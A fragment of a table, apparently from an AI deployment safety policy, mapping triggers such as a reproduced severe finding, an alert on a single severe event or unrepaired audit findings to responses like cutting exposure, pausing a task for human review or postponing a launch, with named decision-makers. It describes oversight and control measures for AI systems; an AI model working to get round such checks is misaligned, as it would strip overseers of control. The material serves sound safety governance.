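| | | A reproduced severe finding | Exposure cut to 10% within an hour | Duty lead |
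| Any stage | Alert about a single severe event | The alert itself | Task paused at once, human review within 15 minutes | Automatic, then duty lead |
| Before the next model | Audits, evaluators' reports, tests built from missed faults | A serious finding without a tested repair | Launch postponed | Chief executive; the head of safety can veto the launch |
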